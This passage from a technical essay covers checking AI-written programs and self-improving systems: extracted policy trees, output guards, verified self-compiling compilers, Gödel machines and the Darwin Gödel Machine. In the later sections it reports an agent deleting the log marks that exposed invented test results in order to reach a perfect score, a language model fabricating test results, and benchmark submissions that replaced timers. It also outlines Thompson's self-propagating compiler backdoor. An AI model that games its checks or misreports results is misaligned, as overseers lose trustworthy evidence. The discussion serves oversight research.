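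A tree is easy to check because each path through it is a short list of inequalities. The Pong tree has 385 endpoints, whereas a network with 300 ReLU neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Each of the five Pong checks took under three seconds. Reluplex, run on a comparable network, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the checks and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The toy game, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, shows the value of a known invariant. Bastani's team set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the proof covers a game of any length. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding one question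 to the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer, and Z3 then completed the proof in under five seconds.

Extraction introduced this mistake, but the team had no way of knowing whether the original network had mistakes of its own. So a reviewer could reasonably prefer the repaired tree, even though it began as an imperfect copy.

The method has limits. Bastani's team gave the tree seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, rather than the screen image. They couldn't prove that it never loses the real Atari game, because they had no exact description of how the game behaves. The half-cheetah tree scored about 4 percent lower than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the loss in performance can be serious when a tree fits the network's behaviour poorly.

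Other researchers have searched for such programs directly, an approach called *programmatic reinforcement learning*. According to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), the older methods need a carefully designed language or template, which limits what the programs can do. Language models remove that need but tend to choose poor numerical constants, so the paper adds a separate numerical search to find better ones. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote controllers for six Atari games with 120 calls in total, and the controllers chose each move faster than a trained network did.

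People often say that programs also cope better with unfamiliar situations. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) found that part of this advantage came from unfair comparisons, in which the programs received only the few relevant facts while the networks received everything. With the same sparse inputs, networks generalized well on some of the same tests. Here too, the structure of the problem explained part of the difference that people had attributed to code.

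### Recovering the algorithm from the weights

MIPS works from the inside of a network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. MIPS then looks for patterns in those numbers. In a network that adds binary numbers, they always fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits of memory would produce. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. MIPS listed how the bits change at each step and searched for the shortest formula that fits. With c and d as the next two digits to add, it found:

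new digit = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

The program uses the addition method children learn at school, but in binary. The team translated it into Dafny by hand and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also have checked them all, but the kind of invariant used in the proof should work for numbers of any length.

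MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The team had dropped every task that a small network did not learn perfectly. MIPS failed when the clusters were too blurred, or when the network used a continuous quantity instead of whole numbers, as it did to find the most common digit. Huang's team thinks a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might.

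### Readable and checkable are different things

MIPS produced two programs that add up the last five numbers in a list. The one without its simplification steps contains lines such as

next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480

and gives no hint of its purpose. The other shifts the last five numbers through five variables and adds them. A person would much rather review the second, but a computer finds both easy. Each only adds and subtracts, so every output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, and comparing the weights proves that the programs are equivalent.

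VIPER's larger trees can also be checked even though they aren't readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always look up the rules behind a deep tree's decision, but people can't work through the tree themselves. CryptOpt's machine code is even harder to follow, yet it has a proof. Google's seven-line scheduling rule is easy to read, but there is no proof of its benefit.

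An author can also make code unreadable on purpose. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles programs so thoroughly that, if two programs of the same length compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have shown how to build it from widely believed but unproven assumptions, though it is far too slow for everyday use. A hostile author could use it to hide a backdoor that makes a program misbehave on one secret input, which nobody else could feasibly find. A reviewer who read all of the scrambled code still couldn't tell whether it came from the harmless program or the copy with the backdoor. Requiring a proof of correctness would still protect the reviewer, even if the code is unreadable.

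### Putting a guard around the network

A reviewer who can't verify a network's weights may be able to verify a small program that checks the network's outputs before they are used. In the version Melo's team describes, a judge checks each output. If the output passes, the system returns it. If not, the system returns a fixed output that is known to pass. Every output the system returns therefore passes the judge, provided that the network always finishes running.

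Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills and must not spend more than $1,000 a day. The guard keeps a running total, which starts each day at zero, and allows a payment p only if

p > 0 and total + p ≤ 1,000

It then adds p to the total. The total starts below the limit and no allowed payment can take it above, so the limit always holds. (Without the condition p > 0, a "payment" of −$500 would make room for more spending.) The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it stays valid after any weight update, unlike a proof about the weights themselves.

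Refusing isn't always safe, since a self-driving car can't simply do nothing. In such cases the guard needs a safe action to fall back on and a model of what happens next. In the toy version of Pong, let d be the distance from the centre of the paddle to the point where the ball will land, t the number of steps left, s how far the paddle moves in a step and L half its length, with s less than L. The paddle can still reach the ball if

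d < L + s × t

The guard lets the network make any move that keeps this condition true. If the network picks any other move, the guard instead moves the paddle toward the landing point, or leaves it still if it already covers that point. This always preserves the condition, because t falls by one and d either falls by s or is already less than L. When t reaches zero, d is less than L, so the paddle hits the ball. The paddle must also be fast enough to reach the next landing point after each bounce. The guarantee holds for a network of any size, however badly trained, provided the model of the ball is accurate.

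A guard also has to control every route to the outside world. A perfect guard on the intended route would not have stopped Anthropic's models from using the internet connection that a configuration error had left open.

Guards work best for rules of the form "this must never happen", where the guard can see the violation coming and block it. They are much less use for other requirements:

- *Getting the job done.* A guard can block bad payments, but it can't make the agent pay the right bills.
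- *Keeping secrets.* A guard sees only the actual output, while noninterference also depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. It would approve every reply from Chlipala's leaking email server.
- *Preventing later harm.* *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that no method can always decide, while a sufficiently general system is running, whether its next action will cause harm. The action might be to start another program, which brings back Rice's theorem. A guard can get around this by blocking that program's forbidden actions as they occur, but only if they pass through the guard.
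- *Judging meaning.* A guard can check that a payment goes to an approved supplier, but not that the supplier's invoice is honest.

Melo's team considers writing the judge the main practical difficulty. For an agent that pays bills, much of the judge fits in a few lines. But when a chatbot advises someone about a job offer, the advice is the action, and a guard would need to determine whether it is good.

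## Accepting a long chain of self-made improvements

The proof about a guard stays valid no matter how often the network behind it changes. Most other checks cover a single change, but an AI system that improves AI systems can produce hundreds of successive changes, each built on the one before. Whether a reviewer can trust the hundredth version as much as the first depends on how the guarantees for the individual changes combine.

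### Proofs, tolerances and tests

Suppose someone proves that each new version of a program gives the same outputs as the version before. By induction, every version then gives the same outputs as the original. If the proof checker is sound, this conclusion is as strong after a million versions as after one.

A guarantee that outputs stay close gets weaker with each step. If each step can move an output by at most ε, then n steps can move it by up to nε. For example, a hundred rounds of compressing a network, each with a proved tolerance of 0.001, can shift an output by up to 0.1.

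Tests are worse, because each accepted change may be wrong. If each of 100 changes is wrong with probability 1 percent, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

| Accepted changes | Each wrong with probability 1% | Each wrong with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

If faults are independent, keeping the chance of any fault in 100 changes below 5 percent requires each change to have less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being faulty. Real faults are seldom independent. If the changes all rely on the same gap in the tests, they tend to be wrong together. For the same fault rate per change, a chain is then less likely to contain any fault, but one that does tends to contain many. If the program being revised also writes the revisions, an early fault can make later ones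 more likely.

For meaning-preserving changes, a reviewer can avoid much of this by testing each version against the original instead of its predecessor. If version 40 introduces a wrong answer for empty lists and later versions preserve it, comparing each of them with its predecessor won't reveal the fault, but each comparison with version 0 might. This method doesn't work for a series of new optimizers, because nobody expects the hundredth to match the first.

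### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers are a good test of the induction argument, because people have used them for decades to build their own successors and it is clear what a correct one must do. Chlipala works through the case in *safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers*. Let C(p) be the machine code that a compiler C produces from a source program p. The correctness theorem is

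for every source program p, C(p) behaves as p specifies.

The compiler C has its own source code, s. If C can compile the language s is written in, the theorem also applies to s. C(s) is then a new compiler that behaves as s specifies, so it is also correct, as is any compiler it builds from s.

A conventional compiler gains little from compiling itself more than once. C and C(s) compute the same function, so they produce identical machine code from s, and the second round's output is a copy of the first's. Further improvement requires either new source code, which needs its own proof, or a compiler that searches for better programs, so that a faster version can try more of them in the same time. Chlipala proposes, as a research challenge, a verified compiler that searches large spaces of programs in parallel. Existing verified compilers search much less.

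The best-known verified compiler that has compiled itself is CakeML, which translates a language of the same name based on Standard ML. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML* (2014), described what was, to their knowledge, the first such case. They did it as follows:

1. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in the proof assistant HOL4.
2. A tool translated the function into a CakeML program and proved that the two behave alike.
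3. They ran the compiler on that program inside HOL4, which gave them the machine code and a theorem about it.

The theorem is therefore about the actual bytes. According to the CakeML project's website, the compiler now produces code for six kinds of processor. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) describes how the team extended the proof down to the circuit description for one of them, a small processor called Silver.

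CakeML's theorem allows the machine code to stop with an out-of-memory error, because CakeML's lists and integers can outgrow any computer's memory. A program that stopped immediately with that error would technically satisfy the theorem. This exception matters for long chains because induction preserves it at every step. If each version of a compiler needed 1 percent more memory than the last, the hundredth would need 2.7 times as much as the original, and every proof would still hold. Myreen calls the exception an "irritating get-out clause", and the team has since developed a way to prove limits on how much memory particular programs use.

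CompCert can't compile itself because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's own language. Fiat Cryptography does compile part of that language, but the part is too small to write the compiler in.

Even for CakeML, the 2014 theorem covers only one round of self-compilation. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, Tan (2017) asked the other developers whether a theorem could cover k rounds, and guessed that it could, with some odd nested assumptions about each run. A reviewer who wants a guarantee for a long chain should therefore ask which rounds took place inside the proof assistant.

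### Trusting trust

Most compilers come with no proof about their machine code, and reading their source code is a poor substitute. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for a character whose number is 11. To add `\v` to a compiler, someone first puts the number 11 in its source code and compiles it. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. The number no longer appears anywhere in the source, but every new compiler still gets it from the machine code of the previous one.

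An attacker can pass on something worse in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognizes the Unix login program and makes it accept an extra password.
2. Add more code that recognizes the compiler itself and inserts both additions into it.
3. Compile this version and install it.
4. Delete both additions from the source code.

The source is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one still contains both additions. A proof about the source wouldn't expose them. Recompiling the compiler with itself wouldn't either, since the corrupted compiler reproduces itself exactly.

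The defence is to bring in a second compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, A is the suspect compiler, s is its supposed source code and T is a compiler from elsewhere:

1. Compile s with T. The result, X, differs from A because T generates different machine code, but X should compute the same function that an honest A would.
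2. Compile s with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A really came from s, then Y and A should be identical, because each is the output of a compiler that follows s, run on s. If A contains a hidden addition, Y lacks it. T can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under these and a few other assumptions, and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate Trojan horse.

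A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to s, so someone still has to review s. The comparison also works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same source. The parallel search that Chlipala proposes could easily break this condition, because the result may depend on which thread finishes first. The compiler would have to record its choices so that a second run could repeat them.

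Similar doubts apply to the proof assistant. HOL4 is an ML program, but *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML didn't support enough of the language to compile it. Compiling HOL4 with CakeML would not have settled the matter, because someone could use a bug in a theorem prover to prove that the prover has no bugs, as *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains. That paper proposes making the trusted base small enough for people to inspect.

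### Changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took the demand for proof as far as it can go. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a proposed rewrite and a proof. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

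making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than continuing with the present code.

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so the machine doesn't simply take the first small gain it finds. A rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the change is useful as measured by the present one, so the machine can't succeed just by changing its definition of success.

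The drawback is that the machine ignores any improvement it can't prove, however large. To adopt a new optimizer, for example, it would need axioms that imply the optimizer will train better networks on next year's data. The axioms could be probabilistic, but someone would have to supply ones that are correct and strong enough to support a proof.

Another difficulty concerns the machine's successors. To show that a rewrite is useful, the machine must consider the rewrites that the new version will make later. The natural argument is that the new version will also act only on proofs, and that whatever it proves will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the last step. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Prov(P) mean "T proves P". *Löb's theorem* is that

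if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P.

So T can prove that its own proof of P would be reliable only when it can already prove P. If T could do this for every statement, it could do it for 0 = 1, and would then prove that 0 = 1. In outline, the theorem follows from a self-referential sentence:

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if Prov(S), then P".
2. T can show that Prov(S) implies Prov(P). Given a proof of S, T can prove "if Prov(S), then P". By checking the given proof, it can also prove Prov(S), and the two together yield P.
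3. By assumption, T proves "if Prov(P), then P". With step 2, this gives "if Prov(S), then P", which is S itself. So T has proved S.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves Prov(S), and S then yields P.

Schmidhuber answers the worry about destructive later changes by requiring the first proof to cover all the changes that follow from it. That is the right requirement, but Löb's theorem means the machine can't meet it by appealing generally to the reliability of its own proofs. It can still reason about particular changes in detail. It can also approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, if it can prove that system reliable, but then each successor would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

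Chains of meaning-preserving changes avoid the problem. To replace a proof checker with a faster one, for example, it is enough to prove that

for every statement and every attempted proof, if the new checker accepts it, so does the old one.

This is a fact about two programs, and nobody has to prove that the logic itself is reliable. People must trust the logic at the start, but later steps require no further trust in it.

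### Changing after a better score

In practice, people accept most improvements on the basis of experiments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the self-improving system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* this way because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help one language model and hinder another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay frozen and only the program changes. Each round goes as follows:

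1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The agent's logs from a coding benchmark go to a language model, which suggests one new feature.
3. The agent adds that feature to its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. Its improvements included more precise file editing and making several attempts at a task before picking the best. When the team used the same unmodified agent to write every change, the gains soon tapered off. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both, so keeping a version for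 further research should be a separate decision from putting it to use.

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent on the full set. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both. Some drop is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. Fresh tasks remove that luck, and the best agent still scored more than twice as high as the original on the full set. The agent from the SWE-bench run also did better than the original on Polyglot, with 28.9 percent against 14.2, although its search had not used that benchmark.

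In a separate, less successful experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to look for a way to stop the language model from sometimes writing out the results of tests it had never run. The scoring program detected invented results using marks that the agent's own code added to its logs. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that added the marks, despite instructions to leave them alone. It still invented results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The team had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the functions.

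Later systems score agents differently or let them change more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores each agent on its whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents can edit even the procedure that produces the modifications. Zhang's team, by contrast, kept the archive and the rule for picking parents fixed.

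### What must stay outside the loop

The agent that removed the marks could do so because part of the measuring equipment was in code it was allowed to edit. A self-improving system needs at least three things that it cannot change on its own authority:

- *The specification.* If the system can edit it, the easiest way to meet a requirement is to delete it.
- *The checker.* A checker that accepts everything is very fast, so a search that rewards speed could easily favour it.
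- *The measuring equipment.* This includes the clock, the test inputs, the logs and the program that adds up the score. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench replaced the timer's own functions.

An agent may make such changes even when its instructions forbid them, as the missing marks show. The scoring program should therefore run as a separate process, use files that the agent can't write to, and collect its own evidence. For example, it can check whether a test ran by recording the command when the operating system executes it, instead of relying on the agent's account.

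People can still improve all three. A faster checker can come with the proof described above, and reviewers can approve a better benchmark. But scores on a new benchmark aren't comparable with earlier scores, so reviewers should run the old versions on it too.

### Where AI development stands

AlphaEvolve is already part of such a loop. It uses Gemini models, and the kernel it made 23 percent faster helps train Gemini models. The 1 percent saving in training time implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5 percent of that time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. The effect on people's time may be bigger, since Novikov and colleagues report that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

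A faster kernel does the same operations in less time, so it can't make a model learn more per operation. That requires better training methods, which people have to judge by experiment.

AI agents can already do much of the practical work on such experiments, but there is less evidence that they can lead the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, though two papers are a small sample. The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes invented test results, so anyone deciding whether to accept a new training method should rerun the experiments rather than rely on the model's summary.

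The induction argument stops when the code is used to train new weights, as most of this code is. Suppose a lab proves that every kernel is equivalent to its predecessor and that every optimizer follows its stated rule. The lab then uses them to train a network, which writes the next kernels and optimizers. The proofs still cover the programs, but, as with Lion, a proof that holds for any training data can't show what the network has learned. This gap does little harm if the network's next kernel comes with a proof, because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs whatever the network has learned. But if the network proposes new training data or a new reward, the lab can only run tests, and the chance of a fault grows with every round.
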